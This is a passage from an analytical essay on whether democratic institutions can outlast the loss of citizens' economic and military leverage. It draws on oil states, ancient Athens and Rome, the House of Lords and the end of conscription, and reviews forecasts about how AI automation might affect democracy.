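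Recent reviews have not resolved the dispute. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil “Rents” and Political Development*, judge that the field is perhaps further from consensus than it was a decade or more earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also find no consensus that the curse exists, but do find substantial evidence that large oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule.

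Smith and Waldner are more sceptical. They argue that the curse is overwhelmingly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears once one corrects for survivorship bias among the small Gulf states. Their reasoning is presumably that similar principalities without oil did not survive as separate countries, so they are missing from the comparison. They suggest that elsewhere oil may even have helped new democracies become established. Mexico and Indonesia both became democracies around the end of the last century despite being major oil producers.

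Together, these studies suggest that large oil revenues that go to the government probably help dictatorships last, at least since the 1970s and in some regions. Nobody has shown that such revenues usually destroy established democracies, but the data include too few democracies living mainly on oil to show that the revenues are harmless to them.

### Norway and Venezuela

Norway is the standard example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. It had universal suffrage from 1913, and oil production began only in 1971, so voters, courts, parties and a free press could watch from the start what the government did with the money. Parliament later set up a fund to save most of the oil income, and governments of different parties have largely kept to the rules for spending it.

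*Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens 2013) explains why this order might matter. In its formal model, a ruler's concessions depend on how much the ruler needs citizens' support and whether citizens can withdraw it without hurting themselves. Existing institutions affect both, and so shape future institutions. Citizens who already control how a ruler spends public money can use that control to keep their rights when oil revenue arrives, but if they lack that control, the revenue removes the ruler's reason to grant them rights. Both good and bad institutions therefore tend to persist, and urging an oil dictatorship to reform its institutions is unlikely to help unless it also becomes less dependent on oil.

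But Norway was also rich, fairly equal and long democratic before it had oil, and democracies like that seldom break down anyway. Guyana, a much poorer democracy, began producing oil in 2019. Swenson and Schmoll find in *Ballots over Barrels* that oil has not fundamentally transformed its politics in the way the resource curse predicts, though a few years is too short a time to judge.

Venezuela is the main counterexample. After a dictatorship fell in 1958, it held competitive elections for four decades while relying largely on oil revenue. Terry Lynn Karl has argued that oil made its democracy stable. She called oil "the single most important factor" behind the conditions that ended military rule and made a negotiated democracy possible. The revenue let the main parties satisfy business, unions and the middle class without taxing any of them heavily.

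That arrangement weakened when oil prices fell in the 1980s and living standards dropped. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, when oil prices were very low, by promising to remove the old parties from power. Prices then rose steeply, and he spent the money on social programmes and rewards for supporters as he took control of the courts and other institutions. When managers and workers at the state oil company joined the strike of 2002–03, he dismissed some 18,000 of them and hired replacements. In 2024, the electoral authorities declared his successor, Nicolás Maduro, re-elected without publishing detailed results.

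Venezuela's old democracy lost credibility partly because oil money ran short. When oil money later became plentiful, it helped Chávez, an elected leader, dismantle that democracy. Most of the damage came after 2006, when Wiens and colleagues' data end. Chávez's mismanagement and the anger of poor voters also mattered, so oil can't explain the whole decline.

Venezuela is also hard to classify by whether oil or democracy came first. Its oil industry developed under dictators, which puts oil first, and the theory then correctly predicts trouble. But the government did not nationalise the industry until 1976, when the country had been a democracy for 18 years. If the decisive moment is when the state takes control of the revenue, as Andersen and Ross believe, democracy came first and the theory fits less well. Either way, an elected leader undermined Venezuelan democracy after forty years of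 elections.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Several writers have applied the resource curse to AI, arguing that a government with income from automated production would need its citizens no more than an oil monarchy needs its own. The comparison is useful for understanding citizens' fiscal leverage, but much weaker for other kinds of leverage.

Norway's citizens kept nearly all of their leverage. Taxes on the rest of the economy still pay for most public spending, and most Norwegians work outside the oil industry, so a general strike would bring the country to a halt. Norway also still drafts soldiers, and it extended conscription to women in the 2010s. Its case therefore shows that democracy can survive when the state has a large income that doesn't come from its citizens' work, but not that democracy would survive if the state no longer needed that work.

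Oil rarely replaces labour across an economy. Oil fields employ few people, but the country still needs teachers and builders, and oil revenue often pays for more of them. Full automation, by contrast, would reduce the demand for workers in every industry at once.

In small Gulf monarchies such as Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, foreigners do most of the work, and the government can deport them if they cause trouble. The rulers need neither their citizens' taxes nor most of their labour, and have kept power for decades while sharing much of the oil revenue with citizens. An automated dictatorship might do the same. But these countries were never democracies, so they aren't evidence of whether a democracy would survive under such conditions.

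Since the 1970s, oil revenue in most exporting countries has gone straight to the state, whereas AI profits go mainly to private companies. An AI economy might therefore resemble the oil states of the 1950s. Foreign companies kept much of the oil income then, and researchers find little evidence that oil hindered democracy in that period. A government in an AI economy like this would still have to bargain for revenue, but with a few companies instead of millions of taxpayers. It would be closer to a modern oil state if it owned the AI systems or could tax them without their owners' cooperation.

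The most encouraging part of the comparison is that today's established democracies would already have voters, courts and parliaments when income from AI arrived, as Norway did when it found oil. Norway had also claimed the rights to its seabed in 1963, six years before the first major discovery there, so no company had yet grown rich enough on Norwegian oil to resist. To follow Norway's example, a democracy would have to establish its claim to a share of AI profits while it could still collect that share without the companies' consent.

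## Historical cases in which the economic or military base of a regime changed

Few oil states were democracies when they began earning oil revenue, so they offer little evidence of what happens when an established regime loses its original economic or military base. Older history includes several such cases. Most of these regimes excluded women and many men from political participation, but they had elections, offices or vetoes that could survive a change in what rulers needed.

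### Athens and its rowers

From 508 to 322 BC, with two short interruptions, the free native men of Athens ran their city through a mass assembly, a council chosen by lot and large citizen juries. An old explanation is that the poor won this power by rowing the warships. The *Constitution of the Athenians*, an anonymous fifth-century BC pamphlet hostile to the democracy, concedes that the poor are right to have more than the rich because they man the ships.

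*The Athenian Navy and Democracy* reports a consensus among historians that naval power played no causal part in the formation of Athenian democracy. Gabrielsen, in *The Impact of the Navy on the Athenian Democracy and the Economy*, considers the link mainly a product of ideology, and describes how recruitment worked in practice. In 362 BC, a rich citizen named Apollodoros had to take a warship to the northern Aegean. Most of the oarsmen whom the state had conscripted for him never turned up, and he sent the others home as unfit. He mortgaged his property to hire better ones, many of them citizens. These rowers clearly had leverage, but they used it to seek higher pay, deserting in large numbers three times.

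The classicist Rosenbloom thinks the sceptics go too far, and the events of 411 BC support him. Athens had lost most of its navy in a failed invasion of Sicily two years earlier. As Carugati and Ober (2024), in *Democratic Collapse and Recovery in Ancient Athens (413–403)*, recount, oligarchs then murdered leading democrats and got the Assembly to hand power to a group of four hundred. But the rowers of the remaining fleet, stationed at the island of Samos, refused to accept this and set up a democratic government in exile. The Four Hundred fell after about four months, and full democracy returned the following year. (The fleet's absence may also have helped the oligarchs at first, since it kept thousands of poor voters away from the Assembly.)

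The second collapse is a better test of the naval theory. When Athens surrendered to Sparta in 404 BC, it lost its empire and had to give up all but twelve of its ships. Its citizen population had probably fallen by more than half during the war, with the heaviest losses among the poor men who rowed. A Spartan general put thirty oligarchs in charge. Yet by September 403 the democrats were back in control, and they rejected a proposal to limit citizenship to property owners.

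| Year (BC) | Athenian fleet | Democracy |
|---|---|---|
| 411 | Most of it lost two years earlier | Overthrown, restored the next year |
| 403 | About twelve ships | Restored |
| 378/7 | Slightly over 100 ships | In place |
| 330/29 | 410 ships | In place |
| 322 | About 365 ships listed shortly before the surrender | Ended on Macedonian terms |

Democracy could evidently exist in Athens with hardly any fleet. *Democracy beyond Athens* (2013), a review of a book by the historian Eric Robinson, counts up to 109 attested democracies in other Greek cities between 480 and 323 BC. Some of these cities, such as Mantinea, were inland.

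This is stronger evidence against the naval theory than against determinism in general. The democrats of 403 BC had beaten the oligarchs' forces in a land battle, so poor citizens could still fight even though they had few ships to row. They were also lucky that Sparta's king preferred a settlement to crushing them.

The eighty years that followed are harder for determinists to explain. With the empire's tribute gone, Athens depended on its rich citizens to pay for the new navy. If power followed leverage closely, the rich should have gained at the expense of the poor, but the democracy lasted longer without an overthrow than it had in the age of empire. Carugati and Ober suggest that it lasted because new laws and procedures limited the Assembly after 403. In the fifth century, a simple majority in the Assembly could overturn any earlier decision, so the rich had no assurance about how much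 it would take from them. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, elites extend the vote because citizens don't believe their promises, but in Athens it was the citizens who had to make their promises believable to the elite.

Athenian democracy ended in 322 BC, after Athens led a Greek revolt against Macedon and lost. Historians have usually blamed the destruction of the fleet, which would fit the naval theory. O'Sullivan (2024), in *The Athenian naval campaign and the failure of the Lamian War*, argues instead that Athens lost because important allies were absent at a critical point in the land campaign and the Greeks misjudged Macedon's willingness to make a truce. The dockyard officials still listed some 315 triremes and probably 50 larger warships at the close of the official year 323/2, compared with about 360 and 50 two years before. Gabrielsen found that in 326/5 the dockyards had main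 masts for only 61 percent of the hulls, so these counts somewhat overstate the navy's strength, but the city clearly still needed rowers.

The Macedonian regent Antipater demanded that Athens adopt a property qualification for citizenship, and he put a garrison above its port. According to Plutarch's *Phocion* (1919 translation), more than 12,000 men lost their political rights because they were poor. That was probably more than half of all citizens. A determinist can count this as a case of force overriding law, but a foreign army imposed the change, and it had little to do with how much Athens needed its own people.

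Lane (2026), in *The Death of Athenian Democracy?*, notes that the Athenians briefly restored democracy in 318, 307, 288 and 229 BC, and that the Assembly, council and courts kept working under very different rulers. In 307 a Macedonian prince gave the poor their vote back, and the grateful Assembly put up gold-plated statues of him and his father. After another defeat in 262, the Assembly still met as regularly as before, but a king decided foreign policy. Lane concludes that Athenian democracy did not end on a single date. Its institutions lasted for centuries after 322, but whether citizens actually governed depended on foreign armies.

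### Rome's Senate under the emperors

The Roman Republic was less democratic than Athens because the votes of the rich counted for more in the assembly that chose the highest officials. But ordinary citizens elected magistrates and voted on laws. They also paid a war tax and served in the legions, which the state raised each year from men who then went back to their farms.

Rome gradually stopped needing most of its citizens as taxpayers or soldiers. After it conquered Macedon in 167 BC, it had so much foreign revenue that it stopped collecting its direct tax on citizens, a little like a modern oil state. Distant wars kept soldiers away for years at a time. In 107 BC the general Gaius Marius enlisted volunteers without property, though historians now doubt that he changed the army as much as older accounts claimed. By the middle of the first century AD, soldiers were professionals who served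 for 20 or 25 years.

Octavian, later called Augustus, became Rome's first emperor after defeating his last rival in 31 BC. He took over the armies but kept the Senate and the magistracies. Devereaux (2024), in *Collections*, a series of essays on ancient history, explains that Augustus needed experienced, educated men to govern provinces and command legions. Rome had no civil service, so the only reliable source of such men was the Senate, a council of former magistrates. The Senate was also dangerous, since senators had murdered his adoptive father, Julius Caesar. Augustus therefore let senators continue to govern but kept control of nearly every province that had an army.

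Voters fared much worse than senators. A law in AD 5 let special groups of senators and other wealthy men vote first, and their choices were almost certain to win. Under the next emperor, Tiberius, elections moved to the Senate, and the assemblies met only to approve the results. Devereaux says the emperor could guarantee victory to his own candidates but usually left many of the other posts to the senators. Senators also governed the richest provinces, which together with Italy held perhaps half of the empire's people.

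This difference is evidence for determinists. All the institutions kept their names, but only those whose members the emperor needed kept some real power, and the rest became ceremonial. The names lasted so long that private citizens still held the consulship, once the Republic's highest regular office, in AD 541.

Augustus created the permanent professional army after he had won the civil wars, so it can't have caused the Republic's fall. Huge numbers of citizen soldiers fought in the wars that destroyed the Republic, and their military leverage had never been greater. Many were poor men from the countryside who wanted land, which their generals could promise them. They used their leverage to get farms rather than to defend the assemblies, much as the rowers of Athens had used theirs to get higher pay.

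Soldiers kept their leverage under the Roman emperors. In AD 69, rival armies put three new emperors on the throne. Professional service had shifted power from the citizens who could be called up to the smaller number who served as soldiers.

### The Italian communes

In the twelfth century, many cities of northern and central Italy governed themselves as communes, with councils and elected officials. They relied on their own citizens to fight, and in 1176 an army made up largely of city militias defeated Emperor Frederick Barbarossa at Legnano. By the late fourteenth century, hired companies did most of the fighting, and single rulers controlled most of the cities.

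Citizens of Italian cities often lost their freedom before they stopped fighting, although Niccolò Machiavelli, who had served the Florentine republic, blamed mercenaries for much of Italy's misfortune. Ferrara accepted a member of the Este family as its lord in 1264, and Verona made Alberto della Scala its captain for life in 1277. The great mercenary companies mostly came later, in the fourteenth century. A lord who had just taken a city also had good reason to prefer hired soldiers to armed citizens, so in some places the change of regime probably caused the change in the army, rather than the reverse.

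However, communes had hired some soldiers from early on, and the shift to mercenaries overlapped with the shift to rule by lords for so long that neither came first everywhere. In *Mercenaries and Their Masters* (1974), the historian Michael Mallett described the move away from militias as gradual. Wars became longer and needed more skill, and citizens divided by feuds didn't trust each other with weapons. Daniel Waley, in *The Italian City-Republics* (1969), largely blamed this factional conflict for the communes' failure. If he was right, violence between factions could have led both to the use of mercenaries and to the rise of the lords.

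Venice and Florence also hired mercenaries but did not soon become lordships. Venice remained a republic until 1797, though from 1297 it increasingly restricted its ruling council to a closed group of families. Florence kept its republican offices into the 1530s, although the Medici family controlled who held them for much of the time after 1434. Florence even tried to return to a militia, and from 1506 Machiavelli organised a new one recruited from the countryside. Spanish troops routed it at Prato in 1512, and the Medici returned to power within weeks.

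The new lords usually kept the old councils and had them grant the lords the powers they wanted. Philip Jones argued in a 1965 article that historians had exaggerated the difference between communes and despots, because small groups of wealthy men had dominated both. In his view, the communes had less self-government to lose than their admirers supposed. These cities are therefore good examples of institutions that continued under new rulers, but they do not reliably show how long self-government lasts after citizens stop fighting.

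### The House of Lords

Britain's landed aristocracy is a case in which institutional persistence favoured an elite. In the 1870s about 7,000 people owned roughly four fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. The greatest of them inherited seats in the House of Lords, which could veto bills passed by the elected House of Commons.

Railways and steamships then brought cheap American grain to Europe. The price of wheat in Britain fell by more than half between the mid-1870s and the mid-1890s, and farm rents fell by roughly a quarter, and by more in the grain-growing counties. Landowners also lost much of their hold over rural voters because Britain introduced the secret ballot in 1872 and gave most farm workers the vote in 1884.

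The Lords' veto survived all this for three decades, and they used it on important matters. In 1893 they rejected self-government for Ireland by 419 votes to 41. After the Liberals won a huge majority in 1906, the Lords blocked their bills on schools, voting and the sale of alcohol. In 1909 they went further and rejected the government's budget, which included new taxes on land and high incomes. The Liberals fought two elections over the issue in 1910 and stayed in office with the help of smaller parties. The king agreed to create enough new peers to outvote the opposition if necessary, and in August 1911 the Lords gave way by 131 votes to 114.

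The Parliament Act of 1911 left Britain's hereditary peers able to delay most bills for about two years, and money bills for only a month. They kept their seats in large numbers until 1999, 88 years after losing most of their power.

Wealth and political support, as well as habit, helped preserve the veto. Many landowners were still very rich, and some had income from mines or city property. The Conservative party, which business owners increasingly supported, found the Lords useful for stopping Liberal governments. Voters sometimes agreed with the Lords. Two years after the Lords rejected Irish self-government, voters gave the Conservatives and their allies a large majority.

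If automation made most people's work unnecessary, voters would, somewhat like the peers, hold a legal power that their economic importance no longer supported. The peers kept theirs for more than thirty years, then lost it after using it to block a tax that a determined majority in the Commons wanted. That is a discouraging precedent for voters who might want to tax the owners of machines. But the peers' opponents had more popular support than they did, whereas owners who wanted to take the vote from everybody else would be a small minority trying to overrule an electorate.

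### The end of conscription

The closest modern parallel to Rome's military change is the end of the draft. Britain called up its last conscripts in 1960 and released the last of them in 1963. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973. France announced in 1996 that it would suspend conscription, and its last conscripts went home in 2001.

Technology helps explain why these countries could do without mass armies. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012; *Journal of Economic History*, 2014), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage studied thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They found that armies grew significantly in the nineteenth century, when railways made it possible to move and supply very large forces. In the late twentieth century, weapons that could strike precisely from a distance made such forces less desirable. They found little evidence that the French Revolution,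 with its ideal of the citizen in arms, was a turning point in how many people states mobilised.

The technological origin of mass armies matters for the theory that they won ordinary people the vote. If new ideas about citizenship had produced both mass armies and mass suffrage, neither need have caused the other. A technological origin makes it more plausible that rulers first needed soldiers and then had to bargain with them. But this can't fully explain mass suffrage, since white men in the United States had the vote before railways carried armies anywhere.

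No one has lost the vote because conscription ended, whatever part conscription played in extending it. A small example is the United States, which lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, largely because men of 18 could be sent to Vietnam. The draft ended two years later, and the voting age stayed at 18. Britain had lowered its voting age in 1969, after it had ended conscription, so military service wasn't the only reason to do it.

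Citizens may still have lost some influence over war. In a 2011 study, Robert Erikson and Laura Stoker compared American men whose birthdays had given them different numbers in the 1969 draft lottery. Those with a high chance of being called up turned more strongly against the Vietnam War than those with safe numbers. Without a draft, most voters lack that personal reason to oppose a war. They can still vote against it but may not care enough to do so.

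A volunteer army still depends on people because it has to persuade them to join and stay. In 2022 the US Army wanted 60,000 recruits and fell about 15,000 short, even though it offered bonuses of up to $50,000 to some who enlisted. Volunteers can also leave when their term ends, and they can refuse to fire on a crowd. The state also needs taxpayers to fund their wages.

But the Army doesn't need most people to serve. About 4 million Americans turn 18 each year, so 60,000 recruits amount to about 1.5 percent of one year's young adults. If 98 percent refused to serve and the other 2 percent enlisted, the Army would still have more than enough. Widespread refusal therefore wouldn't disarm the state, though it might under a draft. Each person who does serve has more leverage, which is roughly what happened in Rome. Modern democracies have so far avoided Rome's fate partly because elected legislatures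 control soldiers' pay and no general can promise his troops farms.

The need for large armies can also return. Sweden ended peacetime conscription in 2010 and resumed it in 2018, after Russia seized Crimea. As long as governments think they may need millions of soldiers again, they have some reason to keep the public's goodwill. Von Knebel expects automated weapons to remove that reason eventually, though he thinks drones are unlikely to replace people in defence entirely in the near term.

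### How long the delay lasts, and how often there is one

How long a regime keeps power after losing its base of support varies widely and depends heavily on when one starts counting.

| Case | Loss of support | Change of institutions | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athens | Fleet and empire, 404 BC | Democracy restored in 403, ended by Macedon in 322 | No clear connection |
| Rome, taxes | 167 BC | Augustus's settlement, 27 BC | 140 years |
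| Rome, army | Recruits without property, 107 BC | Augustus's settlement, 27 BC | 80 years |
| Italian communes | Gradual, 13th and 14th centuries | Lords from the mid-13th century | Order varies |
| House of Lords | Fall in grain prices, late 1870s | Loss of the veto, 1911 | Just over 30 years |
| Britain, conscription | 1960 | None so far | At least 66 years |
| United States, conscription | 1973 | None so far | At least 53 years |
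| France, conscription | 2001 | None so far | At least 25 years |

Rome's delay would be 120 years instead of 80 if we counted to AD 14, when the assemblies lost their role in elections. We also can't average the delays, because in the last three cases political change may still come or may never come. The United States has gone without a draft for less time than the Republic lasted after Marius. Nearly every row is hard to reconcile with strong determinism, but is consistent with a version that allows for a century's delay.

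It's also unclear whether delays of this length would recur with AI. They might be similar in any century if they depend on how long people who grew up under the old rules live, but they could be far shorter if they depend on how fast the economic or military base disappears. British landowners lost part of their income over twenty years, and Roman citizens lost their role in the army over several generations. Nobody in these cases lost every kind of leverage within a decade. Augustus still needed soldiers, and the Italian lords still needed mercenaries and taxpayers.

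Athens shows that a democracy can return after losing most of the fleet that supposedly supported it, and Rome shows that elections can become an empty ceremony without anyone abolishing them. Single cases like these establish that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens. Estimating that would require a list of all the regimes that lost their economic or military base, including those that fell at once and left little trace.

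The cases in this section are not a reliable guide to how often regimes outlast their economic or military base, because they were not chosen at random. Rome and Athens are famous, and people remember the House of Lords' veto because it lasted long enough to cause a crisis. Suppose 100 regimes lost their base, 80 fell within ten years, and 20 lasted for generations. A historian interested in persistence might study five of the 20, while one interested in collapse might study five of the 80, and they would reach opposite conclusions.

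A full list of such cases may be impossible to compile. Even for classical Greece, which is small and heavily studied, the review of *Democracy beyond Athens* added 44 democratic cities to Robinson's inventory of 54 entries. For some cities, the surviving evidence is a coin or a line in a later historian, which may show that a democracy existed but not what supported it or why it ended.

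## Forecasts of what AI will do to democracy

Historical evidence doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often regimes outlive the conditions that first supported them, so forecasts about AI and democracy rest on theory and on assumptions about the technology. Pessimists mostly assume that machines will eventually do nearly all work, while optimists mostly expect many people to stay useful for a long time. The two sides are often forecasting for different economies, so they disagree about politics less than they seem to.

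### The case that democracy will recede

The simplest pessimistic argument relies on history rather than a theory about work. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred nearly all of them were dictatorships. Other social trends have lasted a couple of centuries and then reversed. Witch-hunting, for example, took off in Europe early in the sixteenth century and had practically vanished by the early eighteenth. One forecaster who made this argument in 2021 estimated that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, there is about an 80% chance that a much smaller share of people will live in democracies than do now.

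A crude rule of thumb gives a similar figure. If modern democracy is 200 years old and we are seeing it at a random point in its life, the chance that it lasts at least another *t* years is 200 / (200 + *t*). That is one in six for a thousand years but 80 percent for fifty, so a forecaster can be pessimistic about the next millennium and still quite confident about the next few decades.

The long record is also a poor match for the question, because nearly all of those dictatorships had never been democracies. They can't show how readily a country gives up elections after holding them for a century. And although modern democracy is only about two hundred years old, some trends that young do last, as Christianity did.

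The same forecaster adds a theory, based on Acemoglu and Robinson, in which democracy flourishes between industrialisation and automation. Landowners had much to fear from voters, because a poor majority could easily divide up their estates. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners wanted educated workers, so industrial elites had less to lose from democracy and more to fear from unrest. In a fully automated economy, most people would live on welfare and a few on investments. Voters would again have good reason to demand a large share of the property, and its owners would no longer need workers or fear strikes. The argument holds only if human labour loses nearly all its value, machines can suppress protest, and culture and habit are too weak to sustain democracy alone.

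*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how democracy could decline without anyone overthrowing the government. Governments now depend on people to pay taxes, staff the police and army, and write and apply the law. If AI takes over these roles one by one, a government can carry on without its citizens' cooperation. Elections may continue but matter less, partly because politicians may ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and even what existing law requires. The argument depends on competition as well as capable AI, since Kulveit and colleagues expect those who keep people in charge to fall behind competitors who don't.

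A reply, *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that somebody will still own the machines and hold office. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies would see their power slipping and could cooperate to keep it, as long as their AI systems gave them accurate information. But the reply accepts that everyone else might lose influence. Its argument may reassure people who worry about humanity losing control to machines, but it gives no reason to expect democracy to survive.

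*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios also assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose power. A war, a financial crisis or angry voters could interrupt this process.

Von Knebel reviews the literature on why democracies arise and last, and asks which of these reasons AI would weaken. He concludes that the automation of labour and rising inequality are the main threats, while automated armies and easier repression contribute. He sees two likely routes to autocracy. In the economic one, elites have more to lose from redistribution and less to gain from an educated public. In the military one, rulers no longer need many soldiers and can stop revolts before they start. He bases this ranking on his reading of other people's research, assigns no probabilities, and acknowledges that modern democracy is too recent to provide much data.

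He also argues that democracies spread partly because they outperformed dictatorships, and that AI could remove this advantage. Soviet planners, for example, couldn't process enough information to run an economy well from the centre, but a future dictatorship with AI might be able to. Boix adds in a note that if AI made central planning efficient, control of the state would become crucial and the stakes of elections would rise sharply. Losers would then have more reason to fight the result.

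The evidence for democracy's advantage is mixed, though. Von Knebel cites a finding that income per head rises by about 20 percent after democratisation, but also conflicting studies of whether democracies innovate more. And even if a democracy lost its advantage over dictatorships, it could remain a democracy.

Carvalho more cautiously treats the collapse of democratic institutions as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome, and thinks AI might also bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

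### Why elections might be enough

Boix thinks a full crisis of democracy is unlikely in rich countries if the shock from AI is not too abrupt or large, because high incomes make democracy more stable and politicians who fear losing office will respond to voters' hardship. That condition is important because the pessimists mostly describe a shock that is both abrupt and large.

Boix describes two scenarios, partial and full automation, and in 2021 he considered partial automation more probable. In that scenario, the outcome depends on whether schools can move enough people into the highly skilled jobs that remain. Retraining, one of his main remedies, makes sense only under partial automation, so his optimism extends to full automation only if taxes or shared ownership can replace wages.

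Partial automation may not replace low-skilled workers first, although Boix thought machines would. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, cites data from the AI company Anthropic in which programmers, customer service staff and data entry clerks are the most exposed, and cooks and mechanics are hardly exposed at all. If that order holds, the workers who keep their leverage longest could be numerous and modestly paid, which would be better for democracy than leverage confined to a small professional elite. But the essay also notes that complex jobs combine many tasks and may be harder to automate completely.

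Even in Boix's account, democracies would find it harder to agree on a response than they did in the twentieth century. AI firms that hire few people may resist paying for public health and education, which earlier employers had reason to support, and voters without good jobs may prefer cash to schools. Boix is even more pessimistic about poorer democracies. Automation could bring factories back to rich countries, and governments in poorer ones would have less money to compensate those who lose out.

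Boix and von Knebel disagree about whether AI wealth can move. Boix expects owners to be able to use digital know-how almost anywhere, which would make them less afraid of voters. Von Knebel considers the possibility that data and computing power will resemble oil, which ties owners to one place and gives them more reason to fear taxation. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026), a preprint on the American Political Science Association's server, supports von Knebel so far. It finds that AI's need for computing power has increased investment in fixed assets and concentrated capital, giving technology firms a stronger interest in capturing their regulators. A company can't move a data centre, but it can copy software abroad and build the next data centre there. A government might therefore find existing AI capital easy to tax but still worry about driving away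 new investment.

Wealth may also protect democracy less than Boix believes. Von Knebel cites a 2021 study by Vanessa Boese and colleagues, which found that economic development made democratic decline less likely to begin but gave no protection once it had begun. The pattern is nearly the reverse in the studies by Rau and Stokes and by Brownlee and Miao, where wealth does little to prevent erosion but a lot to prevent breakdown.

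### When money weakens the response

Boix worries most that AI's owners will use their money to make politicians less responsive to voters. The richest 0.01 percent of American households gave 10 to 15 percent of contributions to federal campaigns until the early 1990s, but 40 percent in 2012. These households once gave roughly as much as trade unions did, but by 2012 they gave four times as much. AI had little to do with this change, but it could make the same households richer. AI's owners could also lobby for laws that keep out competitors.

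Bell and Korinek (2024), in *AI's economic peril to democracy*, describe a vicious circle in which inequality weakens democracy, and a weakened democracy is less able to reduce inequality. Whether inequality levels off or keeps growing depends on how much each gain adds to the next. Suppose automation shifts 4 percent of national income to the owners of capital, and each point they gain helps them win policies worth another half point. The further gains are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, so the total approaches 8 points. If each point instead brought them another 1.1, the gains would keep growing until the owners had nearly all national income or something else stopped the growth.

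Nobody has measured this number for AI. A democracy could lower it by limiting donations or strengthening competition policy, both of which Boix recommends.

### Few defenders of persistence under full automation

Few authors argue that today's democratic institutions would survive full automation without major changes. In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht attributes the most optimistic position he has found to Mechanize, a company that favours automating all jobs. On this view, societies have become more generous as they have grown richer, and AI could make a good life so cheap that welfare and charity would easily pay for it. This is mainly a claim about living standards, and people could live comfortably without having any say in government.

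Leicht takes a middle position. He expects institutions to handle the immediate aftermath of full automation quite well, because laws and habits change slowly, but to deteriorate later. Taxpayers now accept welfare partly because most of them work and can imagine losing their own jobs. A small class of owners would not share that risk, and their children might start to see everybody else as freeloaders. By the time citizens noticed the damage, they would lack the leverage to reverse it.

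He also rejects the idea that people would keep leverage as consumers. If the government taxes owners and gives the money to people who spend it on the owners' products, the owners could instead keep the money and buy more themselves. A boycott by people who live on transfers would therefore cost the owners little.

Leicht cites recent cuts in American foreign aid as evidence that governments withdraw even cheap and useful help from people without leverage. But the recipients of foreign aid can't vote in American elections, whereas citizens of an automated democracy could vote in their own. Pensioners are a closer comparison, and politicians have mostly been afraid to cut their benefits. The aid cuts are therefore good evidence of what might happen after citizens lost an effective vote, but weak evidence that automation would take it from them.

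His argument is plausible but has no timetable. He doesn't expect full automation in the foreseeable future, and "quite some time" of institutional inertia could mean ten years or a hundred.

### How complete automation would have to be

Citizens could keep much of their economic leverage until quite late in automation, because the rest of the economy may depend on a few tasks that only people can do. Suppose a port automates until it needs only 20 of its 1,000 workers. Those 20 could still close the port by walking out. But the other 980 would have lost their leverage, and the 20 might bargain for higher pay instead of defending elections. Leverage could therefore become very unequal among workers long before it disappeared.

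People may always prefer human athletes, therapists or priests, so wages need not fall to zero even if machines can do everything. But strikes in such jobs would put little pressure on most governments. Labour's share of income could therefore stay well above zero after workers had lost nearly all their power to disrupt the economy.

Wages are an equally poor warning sign. Transformer's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental work a person can.) In the model, wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough, but they collapse if machines come to do every task that people can. An economy could look healthy for workers on the way to either outcome. Judging citizens' leverage would require knowing how much of the economy could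 run without them, and no government publishes that figure.

### How fast it comes

Voters' chance to respond depends on how many elections they get. In the earlier strike example, half of all workers would join a strike, and a full walkout would initially stop 60 percent of output. The threat fails once that share falls below 10 percent. If automation halves the share every ten years, this takes about 26 years, enough for six or seven elections at four-year intervals. If the share halves every year, it takes about two years and seven months, and some countries would not hold a national election in that time.

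*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) warns that change on this scale could outpace political institutions and erode public trust in them. Forecasts of its speed differ widely. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has said that AI could raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* contrasts this with a Forecasting Research Institute survey of economists, who forecast American unemployment of only 6 percent in 2030 even if AI progresses rapidly. They were much less sure about the longer term, and their forecasts for the share of adults working or seeking work in 2050 ranged from roughly 45 to 65 percent.

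Political responses to economic change can be slow. By the essay's account, adjusting to the Industrial Revolution took most of a century and involved mass campaigns for the vote, socialist parties and several revolutions. That delay favoured workers because they were becoming more numerous and better organised, but in an economy that was replacing them, each year of delay would leave them weaker.

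### Who commands automated force

Soldiers protect democracy partly because a coup leader needs many of them to obey. Suppose a coup requires 20 army units, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of following orders. The chance that all of them obey is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent. If automation reduces the number of units needed to three, the chance rises to 73 percent. Real units watch each other and tend to move together, so a large army offers less protection than this calculation implies, but a coup is still easier when fewer people must cooperate.

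If armed forces were fully automated, the person who decides how they are used might be whoever can change the software, whether a president, a general, a supplier or an engineer. Control could also be divided, so that a legislature and a court had to approve certain uses. These arrangements could matter as much as the weapons, but most forecasts contain little about them. Boix expects countries with robust institutions to prevent abuses by law, which assumes that they pass the laws before a government wants to abuse the technology.

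Machines could conceivably defend a constitution better than soldiers do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, argue that AGI would make it possible to preserve detailed values and build institutions that pursue them for millions of years. Those values could include a democratic constitution. This would be an extreme form of institutional persistence, because the constitution would no longer depend on its citizens' cooperation. But the same technology could preserve a dictatorship just as well. The outcome would depend on who was in charge when the system was built, and citizens might have little chance to correct a mistake.

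Citizens might also gain new ways to fight back. Von Knebel notes that autonomous weapons may become widely available outside governments, which could make rulers fear revolt again. Boix suggests that opponents who can no longer organise protests might attack AI systems instead. But a handful of people could do either without majority support, so fear of such attacks would not necessarily make governments democratic.

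### Whether voters act in time

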